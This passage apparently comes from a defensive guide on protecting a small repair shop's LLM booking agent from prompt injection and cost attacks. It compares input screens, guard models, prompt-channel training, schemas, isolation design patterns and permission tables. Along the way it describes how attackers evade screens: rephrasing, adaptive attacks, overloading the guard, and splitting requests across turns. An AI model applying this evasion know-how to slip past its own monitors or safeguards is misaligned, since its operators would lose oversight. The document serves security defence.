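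However, the ceiling makes the service easier to shut down. On Fable 5.2, without caching, $10 pays for the input of about 75 ordinary booking changes, or for only eleven requests that run to the ten-step cap. One person could therefore close the booking agent for the rest of the day with twelve such requests, at no cost to themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for a single session, where an attack either exhausts the budget and interrupts the task or, if there is no budget, keeps raising the cost.

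Dividing the allowance into shorter periods would shorten each outage, but the attacker could return when the next period began. It probably makes more sense to reserve part of the budget for confirmed customers, as with the GPU, and to decide in advance what the agent does when the rest runs out. OWASP recommends "graceful degradation", in which a service under heavy load keeps some of its functions. The shop might switch to a cheaper model or show its phone number.

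### Making each request cost something

An operator can require payment or proof of work without knowing who its clients are. The client must then spend money or computing time on each request, so using a hundred false identities takes a hundred times as much as using one.

With proof of work, the client's device must solve a computational puzzle before the server accepts a message. But a puzzle that an ordinary phone can solve costs an attacker almost nothing. Suppose a puzzle takes ten seconds and a rented processor core costs $0.04 an hour. Each message then costs the attacker about a hundredth of a cent, while a ten-step request on Fable 5.2 could cost the shop $0.86. The puzzle would have to take more than 21 hours for the attacker's cost to match the shop's.

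Puzzles don't protect the shop much better when it uses its own GPU, where the comparison is in seconds of computing time rather than dollars. A three-step request takes 15 seconds of GPU time, so a client using one processor core to solve ten-second puzzles could send requests faster than the GPU could answer them. The shop could make the puzzles harder as the queue grew, but customers with old phones would then wait longest.

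An operator can charge clients exactly what their requests cost. If the shop charged $1 per request and capped each request at ten steps, the fees would cover a flood of requests on Fable 5.2, though the shop could lose that money if the cards were stolen and their owners asked for refunds. But few people would pay $1 to ask when a bicycle shop opens. Customers would more easily accept a refundable deposit on each repair, because they already expect to pay for the repair. A deposit would also make it more expensive to fake the bookings that the shop uses to set its quotas.

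## Does screening clients' messages work?

Quotas and deposits limit how much a client can send, whatever the messages contain. Input screening checks each message before the agent acts on it and blocks any that look hostile. The repair shop's software would screen each message before adding it to the context, so a blocked message would never reach the model that can call the refund tool.

Screening clients' messages stops many common attacks. It also blocks some honest clients, and often blocks more of them than attackers. It can't detect a hostile request that reads like an ordinary one.

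### How a screen decides

The simplest screen is a phrase list. The software blocks any message that matches a suspicious phrase or pattern on the list. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built one with patterns for commands to override instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play and encoded text. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in their main test. David C of the NCSC advises operators to be wary of blocking known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

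A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

A guard model is usually a larger language model. The software gives it the message along with a question, such as whether the text tries to override an assistant's instructions. Two open-weight examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Their developers trained them mainly to recognise harmful content in chats, which overlaps only partly with prompt injection.

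A purpose-based screen also uses a language model, but gives it a description of the agent's job. The repair shop's description might permit questions about opening hours, bookings and refunds for cancelled repairs. The screen would then block anything not on that list, including many new attacks but also a harmless request for a poem.

### The case for screening

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the easiest defence to adopt, because they need no change to the agent or its model. The repair shop could put one in front of the agent it already has.

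Screens work well against attacks that resemble their training examples. One of Shire and Kim's own classifiers caught at least 95% of each of six kinds of attack, while blocking about 1% of the harmless messages in the same test. Many attackers reuse methods that have worked elsewhere, so a screen that catches familiar attacks is worth having.

Even a screen that misses some attacks can make repeated attempts much less likely to succeed. Suppose each hostile message has a 25.8% chance of succeeding against the shop's model, the rate at which planted instructions succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, and a screen catches 90% of such messages. If the screen's misses were independent of the model's failures, the chance of success would fall to 2.6% per attempt, and from 95% to 23% over ten attempts. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since an attacker learns from each blocked message.

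Rejecting a message is also quick. If the shop's GPU needed half a second to screen a message, rejecting it would take a thirtieth as long as a three-step booking change.

Finally, a screen leaves a record. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that Uber uses for its agents, which logs every decision with the version of the rules that produced it. The repair shop's owner could check such a log for repeated attempts, as with refused refunds. Narisetty and colleagues favour checks outside the model, but still see value in screens as one of several layers.

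### How much do screens catch?

Shire and Kim tested several publicly downloadable screens at their default settings. The attacks were single messages in English, fixed in advance, so this test is closest to direct injection. The last column covers 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or otherwise resemble attacks.

| Screen | Attacks caught | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts blocked |
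|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B (guard model) | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI (classifier) | 94.4% | 80.4% |

DeBERTa-PI caught the most attacks, but it also blocked four-fifths of the harmless prompts. The phrase list did badly both at catching attacks and at letting harmless prompts through. An attack counted as a success if it got past the screen, whether or not a model would then have obeyed it.

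Larger guard models did little better against indirect injection. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted hostile instructions in the files and program output that a command-line agent reads. They compared defences with five agent models on 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks, choosing tasks where undefended attacks often succeeded. Llama-Guard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B ran locally and checked each piece of outside text, and the software replaced anything they flagged with a fixed notice.

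Without a defence, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Screening with Llama Guard reduced this to 44.0%, and screening with Qwen3Guard reduced it to 43.8%. Changing the agent's prompt worked much better. When the prompt told the model to follow only its original task, and repeated this after every piece of outside text, the rate fell to 14.3%. Marking outside text with labels reduced it to 25.7%.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers tried the prompt-based defences on only seven tasks for four of the five models. The language model that judged the results also missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks that human reviewers found in a sample weighted towards disputed cases. Both problems are probably too small to explain a gap of 30 points. However, the best-performing prompt wouldn't protect the repair shop from its clients, because it tells the model to trust the user's task,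 and a hostile client's attack would be part of that task.

Liu's test, which also concerns indirect injection, covers fifteen classifiers, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in one collection and 2.1% in another. Its training data included 1,116 complete inputs from the first collection. A classifier from Horizon-Labs did best on both tests involving agents, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks. It caught only 37.7% in the first collection. Its developers had trained it on the kind of text agents read.

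A published score is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on an operator's own traffic. Liu recommends testing on the text the agent handles. For the repair shop, that means old customer messages and some known attacks.

### Comparing a request with the agent's job

Pal and colleagues designed Uber's screen to stop direct attacks. They tested it on messages for four kinds of agent: office work, team chat, banking and travel. Some messages were attacks, and others were requests meant for a different agent, such as asking the banking agent to book a hotel. Their figures combine results for clients' messages and agents' replies, which Uber also screens.

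| What the screen received | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted requests | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

A list of permitted requests worked far better than a list of forbidden ones, mainly because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. Using both lists caught a few more attacks but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked.

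The test somewhat favours the permitted list. The researchers labelled the messages using the same list as the screen, and revised the list after studying its mistakes. Most of the attacks came from templates. Pal and colleagues report that in live use, the screen blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should block.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Microsoft, based on 887 synthetic examples for 35 agents. A language model sorted each example into one of four classes: harmless, out of scope, deliberate misuse of the agent for another job, or malicious. The researchers scored its sorting with F1, which is high only when a screen finds most members of a class and rarely applies the label wrongly.

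When the model received the agent's raw settings and the organisation's policies, its F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 8%. The score rose to 76% when the model received a structured profile made from the same documents, listing the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and limits. Most of the improvement came from requests that the model had previously classified as harmless. A small operator can do the same with little work, since the repair shop's profile would fit on a page.

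The malicious examples included 104 direct attacks and 81 indirect ones, and the main results don't separate them. In another experiment, a model used the profile to rewrite or block messages before a simulated agent answered. The agent fully refused 66% of malicious requests, up from 44%, and 85% of out-of-scope requests, up from 49%. But it fully carried out 91% of harmless requests, down from 97%.

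The delay can be small. On one data-centre processor, Uber's screen had a median response time of 19 to 25 milliseconds at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, and answered 90% of requests within about 61 milliseconds. The guard model writes only one token, and about 93% of its input is fixed instructions that the server can cache. Copty and colleagues didn't measure delay. They used a large model and suggest that a smaller one could replace it once the profile exists.

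### Harmless messages that look suspicious

A customer of the repair shop might write, "Please ignore my last message, I meant Friday." Another might ask how to cut through a bicycle lock after losing the key. Both are ordinary messages for a bicycle shop, but the first resembles an attempt to override instructions and the second a request for help with theft.

Shire and Kim measured this kind of over-blocking with 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they mentioned security, instructions or related subjects. Their best classifier blocked 31% of them, compared with 1.2% of the harmless messages in the ordinary test. These prompts were meant to be difficult, so a typical operator should expect a lower rate, though one whose clients often write about such subjects could come closer to 31%.

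Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, the classifier was confidently wrong about roughly a third of the difficult harmless prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9. Training it on more harmless examples nearly eliminated the errors on prompts the researchers had written, but many errors remained on prompts from real conversations.

Some guard models can wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when they contain more suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words that often occur in attacks. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, while two other guard models flagged none.

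Error rates on everyday prompts are usually lower. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%). *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports error rates from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service.

Classifiers can make many more errors when the text is in an unfamiliar format. One classifier in Liu's test flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the harmless records that a customer-service agent retrieved. Another gave its highest score to a routine confirmation that a password had changed. If the repair shop used such a classifier to screen booking records as well as messages, the classifier might block most of the agent's work.

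### Why most blocked messages can be honest

Suppose an operator much busier than the repair shop receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 are hostile. Its screen catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The screen stops 45 attacks and misses 5. It also blocks 2% of the 9,950 honest messages, which affects 199 clients if each sends one message. Only 18% of the 244 blocked messages are hostile.

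Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. The screen classifies most honest messages and most attacks correctly, but honest messages are so much more common that the small fraction it wrongly flags outnumbers the attacks it catches. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Hostile messages stopped | Honest messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are hostile |
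|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 50 | 199 | 18% |
| The screen catches every attack | 50 of 50 | 199 | 20% |
| The screen wrongly flags 0.1% | 45 of 50 | about 10 | 82% |
| 8% of messages are hostile | 720 of 800 | 184 | 80% |

Catching every attack barely changes the share, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% raises it to 82%. An operator comparing screens should therefore check the false-alarm rate first, then how many attacks each screen catches at that rate.

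The share of messages that are hostile matters just as much, but few operators know what theirs is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that roughly 8% of the queries deployed language models receive are malicious, but that average may not apply to a bicycle shop.

Researchers have found the same effect in monitors that watch an agent's behaviour. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs contained a successful attack. In *StepShield* (2026), at a base rate of about 8%, around 60% of a language model's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of a pattern-matching monitor's.

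The repair shop might get 100 messages a day. At the rates in the original example, it would receive one hostile message every two days and block about two honest customers a day. The owner could read every blocked message and phone the customers, which the larger operator would find much harder. The owner would then also know how many messages the screen had blocked wrongly. Pal and colleagues point out that the number of blocked messages doesn't show this, so somebody has to read them.

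How much harm a block does also depends on what happens next. A model that refuses a request may accept a clearer version, but a blocked message never reaches the model. A client who sees only an error may give up, so the shop could show its phone number instead.

### Attackers who adapt

According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks in 2025 to twelve published defences, including several screening systems, and defeated most of them.

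Since then, several groups have trained or tested screens against attackers that adapt. In *FORK* (2026), an attacker and a guardrail took turns improving against each other, and the attacker had five attempts at each target. The average attack success rate was 51.0% against the original guardrail. It fell to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and 32.7% after its second, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% as the attacker kept making small gains against each new version.

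The guardrail reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 97% to about a third. But the researchers measured these rates on the same 65 pairs of cases they had used for training, so new cases could be harder to defend.

Two other projects concern indirect injection. *WARD* (2026) retrains a guard for web-browsing agents on the attacks that get past it. In its comparison of existing guards, Llama Guard 4 caught between 0.3% and 55% of attacks, depending on the collection. *SpanGuard* (2026) divides a tool's output into blocks and judges each one separately, so an attacker has less room to hide an instruction among harmless text. It remained highly resistant to two automated searches for attacks that could evade it. Neither project tested attacks in a client's own messages.

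### The cost of running a guard on one GPU

A guard model shares the GPU with the agent's model. At 8-bit precision, a guard with 8 billion parameters would take about 8 GB of the repair shop's 12 GB of free memory, leaving room for three contexts of 10,000 tokens instead of nine. Uber's guard is fast because it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, but all 30 billion must be in memory, which takes about 30 GB at 8-bit precision, more than the shop has.

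Pal and colleagues compared several guard models on one of Uber's agents and found that the smaller ones blocked more legitimate requests. The 30-billion-parameter model blocked at most 1%, while Qwen3-8B blocked 7 to 15% and Qwen2.5-7B blocked 16 to 23%. But the large model let through 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% for Qwen3-8B. Uber still chose the large model because the smaller ones turned away too many customers.

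The shop could save memory by using its main model as the guard too. Liu tested two general-purpose models of about that size as judges. They caught between 54% and 78% of indirect attacks on agents at a 1% false-alarm rate. Newer models may do better. A trained classifier with 300 million parameters needs about 0.6 GB of memory and could run on the shop's ordinary processor, but it wouldn't take the shop's rules into account.

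A client can also mislead a guard model, because the guard, like the agent, reads the client's text as part of its prompt. Using the same model as both guard and agent may make this worse, because one message might then fool both in the same way.

Long messages and heavy traffic make screening harder. Some classifiers read only 512 tokens at a time, so Copty and colleagues had to divide longer conversations into overlapping pieces to screen all of the text. Uber rejects anything above a size limit before it reaches the GPU, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. If a flood of messages delays the guard, the shop's software must either let messages through unscreened or hold them back. An attacker who overloads the guard can therefore bypass screening in the first case or shut down the booking service in the second.

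Somebody also has to keep the screen up to date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) explains that detection rules miss genuinely new forms of attack, and that a screen which stores past attacks can recognise a new form only after encountering it. The paper's system looks for failures in live traffic and retrains the guard on them, but the repair shop may see too few attacks to learn from. Uber tests each change to its lists on three sets of messages, tries it on live traffic without enforcing it, and has a person approve it. A purpose-based screen would suit the shop better than one based on known attacks, because its services change less often than attackers' methods.

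Most of these screens judge one message at a time, so a client can spread a forbidden request over several harmless-looking ones. Pal and colleagues say their results don't cover attacks over several turns or unauthorised tool calls mid-task.

Even a purpose-based screen with no false alarms would let through a polite request to move a neighbour's repair to Friday. The travel agent in Uber's test must not change another user's booking, but a screen that checks only the message can't enforce that rule unless the client mentions that the booking is someone else's.

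## Do forms and fixed actions work better than free text?

Screening messages requires judging whether each one is hostile. An operator can avoid much of that judgement by limiting what clients can send or what their words can affect. These limits can make some harmful outcomes impossible, which screening can't do, but they don't establish whether a booking belongs to the client asking about it.

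People use the word "structured" for four different measures. A typed client interface restricts what a stranger can send by replacing free text with menus and fields, such as a date picker. A separate prompt channel lets the text through but marks it as data, and developers train the model not to follow instructions in data. An output schema restricts the form of what the model writes by listing the fields a tool call must contain and the type of value in each. Finally, an operator can design the whole agent so that a model that has read untrusted text can't choose any action that matters.

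### Separate channels inside the prompt

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models something like the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. The application supplies the operator's prompt and the outside data separately. Ordinary software joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each part begins. It also deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens, so an attacker can't forge a boundary.

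Markers alone do little, so the team also trained the model to respect them. Half the training examples were ordinary. In the other half, wherever an example included data, the team added a second instruction to the data and gave an answer that ignored it. The model learned to follow instructions in the prompt and ignore those in the data.

The team tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters. The strongest hand-written attack succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models, and no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time after training. Simpler measures worked much less well on one of the models, Llama. That same attack still succeeded 85% of the time with quotation marks around the data, and 39% of the time with the task repeated after the data. But an automated attack that uses the model's parameters still succeeded more than half the time against both trained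 models, and the parameters of a model like the repair shop's are public.

A newer method does better. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on inputs that contained planted instructions. For each token the model wrote, they calculated how likely the original model would have been to write it without the planted instruction, and they discouraged tokens that were likely only because of the instruction. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defence and gave it ten attempts per example. The attacks succeeded on 9.0% of examples against their model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method in the same line of research. A weaker adaptive attack had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 5.5% of the time, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could also succeed against their model more often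 than 9.0% of the time.

Neither method suits the repair shop's current agent, because its clients' messages are supposed to be instructions. Peng and colleagues' method doesn't cover malicious users. Chen, Piet and colleagues' method doesn't cover open-ended chatbots, because people are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are instructions.

### Output that fits a schema

A model server can force the model's output to fit a schema by ruling out, at each step, every token that would violate the schema. The shop's software then never receives a tool call that lacks a date or has a sentence where a number should be.

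Values can fit a form's required format and still be nonsense. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, includes a sample schema for booking a calendar event. The schema requires the date to have four digits, two digits and two digits, so it accepts 2026-99-99, and it lets the attendee's name be any text. Separate code then compares the values with the correct ones.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured the gap between valid form and correct content. Four open-weight models turned 300 synthetic restaurant orders into structured objects, first with the schema only described in the prompt and then with the schema enforced. Each table cell gives the share of all 300 orders before and after enforcement.

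| Model | Output fitted the schema | Order exactly right | Accepted an order it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Enforcing the format made every model's orders correctly formatted but made little difference to whether they were right. Llama-3.1-8B, the closest of the four to the shop's model, accepted fewer bad orders with enforcement, but of the 300 orders, it still wrongly accepted 25 of the roughly 120 it should have rejected or queried. In one case, a customer who wanted no dairy asked for cheese sauce on their fries, and Qwen3 produced a correctly formatted order for it. The last column is a better guide to harm than the middle one, which counts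 even leaving out a default size as a failure.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a schema on tool calls also improved their format more than their correctness. It raised the share of well-formed calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. It did not raise the share of correct calls from Llama and Mistral models that already wrote well-formed calls.

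These mistakes happened without an attacker. A call can also be exactly what the client asked for, even though the client has no right to it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, points out that a schema checks names and types but not authority. A call to move booking 104127 to Friday is identical whether or not the client owns that booking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a well-typed email call whose body contains customer data from a different task.

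### Six designs that limit what untrusted text can affect

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that attackers will sometimes fool any current model. They propose six designs to stop untrusted text from triggering a harmful action after a model reads it. They support these designs with ten worked examples rather than experiments. They treat direct and indirect injection as one problem, although several designs work only if the person making the request is honest.

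In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model reads the request and writes a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any results. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the model lists two calls, first to read the calendar and then to email the boss. Software runs only those two calls. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email contains.

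Code-then-execute replaces the list with a short program, which can include conditions. An agent for the repair shop could write a program that tries Friday, then Saturday if Friday is full. When the program needs to interpret untrusted text, it passes it to a model without tools. CaMeL is a developed form of this design.

The dual-model design splits the agent's work between a privileged model, which chooses the tool calls and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text and has no tools. If the agent must reply to an address somewhere in a long email, the quarantined model finds the address and stores it under a label. The privileged model writes a call to send the reply to whatever is under that label, and ordinary software fills in the address when the call runs.

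The privileged model therefore can't base a decision on what the text contains. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relax this restriction by letting the quarantined model pass on numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. Their shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. They allow only short lists of values, because a long list of numbers could encode a message. No attack succeeded in their three case studies. They don't try to defend against false information, so a fake review can still earn a high score.

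In a map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, and a later step combines the answers. For example, when an agent collects this month's invoices, one model per file answers only whether that file is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included among the invoices, but it can't change how the agent treats the other files.

With an action selector, the model translates the client's message into one of a fixed set of actions, and the result goes straight to the client without passing through the model. For a customer-service agent, these actions might include sending a link to the client's last order or directions to the password settings.

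In context minimisation, software removes a client's message from the context once the model has acted on it. Suppose a client asks a car dealer's agent for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes the quote. In a medical example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the model's summary of a patient's message could carry hostile text into the next step. They suggest a summary with fixed fields and no free text.

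| Design | What it rules out | What it gives up | When the client writes the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan then execute | Planted text adding a tool call | Changing course after seeing a result | No help, because the client shapes the plan |
| Code then execute | Planted text changing the program | Decisions the program didn't anticipate | No help, because the client shapes the program |
| Dual model | Planted text reaching the model that acts | Decisions based on the text itself | Helps only if the operator sets the task and the client's words go to the model without tools |
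| Map-reduce | One document changing the treatment of another | Comparing documents while reading them | Helps if the operator sets the task and clients supply the documents |
| Action selector | Actions outside the list, and any influence from results | Replies and further steps that depend on results | Helps, but the client can trigger anything on the list |
| Context minimisation | The client's wording affecting later steps | Replies to details the query left out | Helps only after the software removes the message |

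An action selector is only as safe as the least safe action on its list. If the list includes "issue a refund", a client can ask for a refund, and the model will be working as designed when it selects that action.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a booking assistant whose user asks about a friend's reservations. None of the six designs solves this problem, and they recommend giving the agent only the access that the user has, which requires an ordinary ownership check.

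Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found that some that restrict actions used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. They argue that many defences look good because the usual benchmarks contain few tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. Looking up a free slot is a mild example, since the agent's next step depends on the answer.

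### Rebuilding the repair shop's interface

Suppose the repair shop replaces its message box with a form. The client picks one of five actions: see the opening hours, look up a booking, change a booking, request a refund, or email the booking details. The date field accepts only days when the shop is open, and the booking number must have six digits. The only free-text box is labelled "describe the fault" and takes up to 500 characters.

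Ordinary code matches each action to one of the agent's five tools, so the model no longer chooses any. The model reads only the fault description and returns one of eight fault types and an estimate of the work time in quarter-hours, up to four hours. The mechanic sees both, along with the client's own words. Code copies the fault type and the estimate into the booking and uses them for nothing else. Santos-Grueiro calls this kind of permission a typed release, in which a value taken from untrusted text may fill only one named field.

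The separate prompt channels are now useful too, because the model needs only the shop's instruction to classify the fault, and the whole description can go in the data channel. The model that Peng and colleagues trained would need about 27 GB at 8-bit precision, which is more memory than the shop's GPU has, but the StruQ team used models close to the size of the shop's.

| What a hostile client might want | Free-text agent | Form |
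|---|---|---|
| To talk the model into calling the refund tool | Possible | Impossible, since the model has no tools |
| To send their own wording from the shop's email account | Possible | Impossible if code fills in a fixed template |
| To get the agent to promise something the shop doesn't offer | Possible | Impossible, since the model writes no replies |
| To keep the agent running for fifty steps | Possible without a cap | Impossible, since a form needs at most one step |
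| To have the fault misclassified | Possible | Possible |
| To plant text that somebody else's agent will read | Possible | Possible |
| To request a refund that isn't due | Possible | Possible |
| To move a neighbour's repair | Possible | Possible |

The form also saves a lot of computing. Moving a repair used to take the model three steps and about 16,500 tokens of reading. Now the model does no work unless the client describes a fault, and then it reads perhaps 700 tokens.

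A hostile description can still affect the fault type and the estimate, but the owner can work out the maximum damage in advance. There are 128 possible outputs (eight fault types times sixteen estimates), and the worst reserves four hours of the mechanic's time for a flat tyre. A client could do the same by lying about the fault, without attacking the model.

The stored text is harder to contain, because if the owner later asks an assistant to summarise the week's repairs, it will read every description, and an instruction in one of them becomes an indirect injection. Santos-Grueiro's rule is to treat such text as untrusted again whenever a new agent reads it. The owner could also use map-reduce, with a separate model for each description, so that one client couldn't change how the assistant describes another's repair.

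The form accepts the refund request whether or not the shop cancelled the repair, so the code behind the menu has to check the shop's records or pass the request to the owner. But a client can't change the code's decision by pleading repeatedly, as simulated customers did with airline agents.

The neighbour's repair remains the hardest case. The client picks "change a booking", enters the neighbour's booking number and chooses Friday, and every field is valid. A form may even make this easier to do in bulk, because a script can fill in fields faster than it can exchange messages with a slow model. If the shop numbers its bookings in sequence, a client who has one number can easily guess others. Long random numbers would make guessing impractical, but they wouldn't stop someone who had seen the neighbour's receipt.

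### Does a full menu make the model unnecessary?

Fixed actions work better than free text for most of this form. Ordinary code handles the opening hours, look-ups, date changes and emails, and a conventional booking page could do the same without a GPU. If the shop's clients rarely want anything else, the owner should probably consider doing without the model, which would also remove the risk of prompt injection.

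The model is still useful for interpreting text. Few customers can name the part that has failed, but many can write that the bike clicks when they pedal uphill. A mechanic could interpret that too, but wouldn't be available when a customer is choosing a slot at midnight and the software requires an estimate of how long the job will take.

The model could also help people who dislike forms. A client would type a request in their own words, the model would fill in the fields, and the client would check the result and submit it. A hostile client who fooled the model would get only a completed form, which they could have filled in by hand. This holds as long as the software treats the form as no more trustworthy than one filled in by hand. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026) describes a speech and vision system with a similar split. Its model interprets open conversation, while fixed checks control authentication,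 limits on values and permission to act.

The client's check also matters for honest people. In Li's test, Llama-3.1-8B got only 36% of orders exactly right even with the schema enforced. A newer model would probably do better on a form with three fields, but an unnoticed error could still put someone's repair on the wrong day.

The form's main drawback is for clients whose requests aren't on the menu, such as a parent who wants to bring in two bicycles under one booking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an action selector to block harmless requests that its developers didn't think of, but they don't measure how often this happens. The shop could add an "anything else" option that sends the client's words to the owner instead of the model.

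### What MCP and A2A specify

Some clients are programs, which may reach an agent through a shared protocol rather than a web page. Two relevant protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents send tasks to one another.

Every MCP tool has a schema for its inputs, and Model Context Protocol (2025) requires servers to validate all inputs. A proposal published by the Model Context Protocol project would let a schema include conditions, so the shop could require a booking number for a refund but not for the opening hours. The project also applies schemas to requests that ask the user for information, which gives operators a standard way to show a client a form.

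However, most of this typing applies between the model and the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", so the client's free text usually still reaches a model that decides which tool to call. A tool with a single text field named "request" would also satisfy the protocol but restrict almost nothing.

MCP's error handling is better suited to honest users than to hostile ones. When a tool rejects a date in the wrong format, the protocol recommends returning the error to the model so that it can correct the call and retry. It recommends the same for violations of business rules. If the shop's refund tool returned an error explaining that refunds are only for repairs the shop cancelled, the model might pass that on to a client, who would then know what to claim. The tool could instead return a refusal with no explanation and record the reason in the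 shop's log.

A2A leaves more open. Version 1.0, which its developers froze in March 2026, lets a message contain text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project. An agent publishes a card listing the kinds of input it accepts, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as media types. A media type can specify JSON, a common format for structured data, without requiring that the data include a date or a booking number. The card also lists the agent's skills, but these are "largely a descriptive concept", according to the same page.

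An operator can still build a strict interface on A2A. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that software now identifies certain objects by which field is present. The shop's server could therefore reject any message part that contains text, accept only structured data, and check that data against its own schema. The card can also require clients to authenticate, so the server would know which agent sent a form. The server would still need the shop's records to decide whether that agent may move booking 104127.

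## Can checks outside the model stop an action it has agreed to?

The shop can make that decision with an action check, ordinary code that runs between the model and the tools. When the model writes a tool call, the code compares the tool, the values in its fields and the client's verified identity with fixed rules, then runs or refuses the call. The code does not use the conversation in this comparison, so a client who has convinced the model still gets only what the rules allow.

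Suppose a stranger persuades the shop's model that booking 104127 is theirs, and the model writes a call to move the booking to Friday. Without an action check, the software would run the call using the shop's access to the records. With one, the software checks who has logged in, finds that nobody has, and refuses the call.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Narisetty and colleagues trace action checks to two ideas from the 1970s. Least privilege means giving each program only the access its job requires, a design principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. A reference monitor is a component that checks each attempt to use a resource against a policy. James Anderson described it in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It must catch every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

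A page of code that checks tool calls against a table can meet all of these requirements, but a refund rule in the system prompt meets none of them. The model may overlook the rule, a client's message can override it, and nobody can inspect 8 billion parameters to confirm that the model will follow it.

To decide what the table should contain, David C of the NCSC recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The rule comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and a developer, Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads email from anyone, for example, should have only the tools its operator would give to anyone. At the repair shop, the agent should be able to do only what the client it's talking to is allowed to do.

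### A permission table for the repair shop

| Tool | Anonymous visitor | Customer with a verified booking | Staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the opening hours | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read a booking | Refuse | Their own only | Any |
| Change a booking | Refuse | Their own, to a free slot, up to three times | Any |
| Issue a refund | Refuse | Hold for the owner | Hold for the owner |
| Send an email | Refuse | Fixed template, to the address on the booking | Fixed template, to the address on any booking |

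The code blocks any call the table doesn't cover. If the owner adds a sixth tool and forgets to update the table, nobody can use the tool, which is a nuisance but harms no one.

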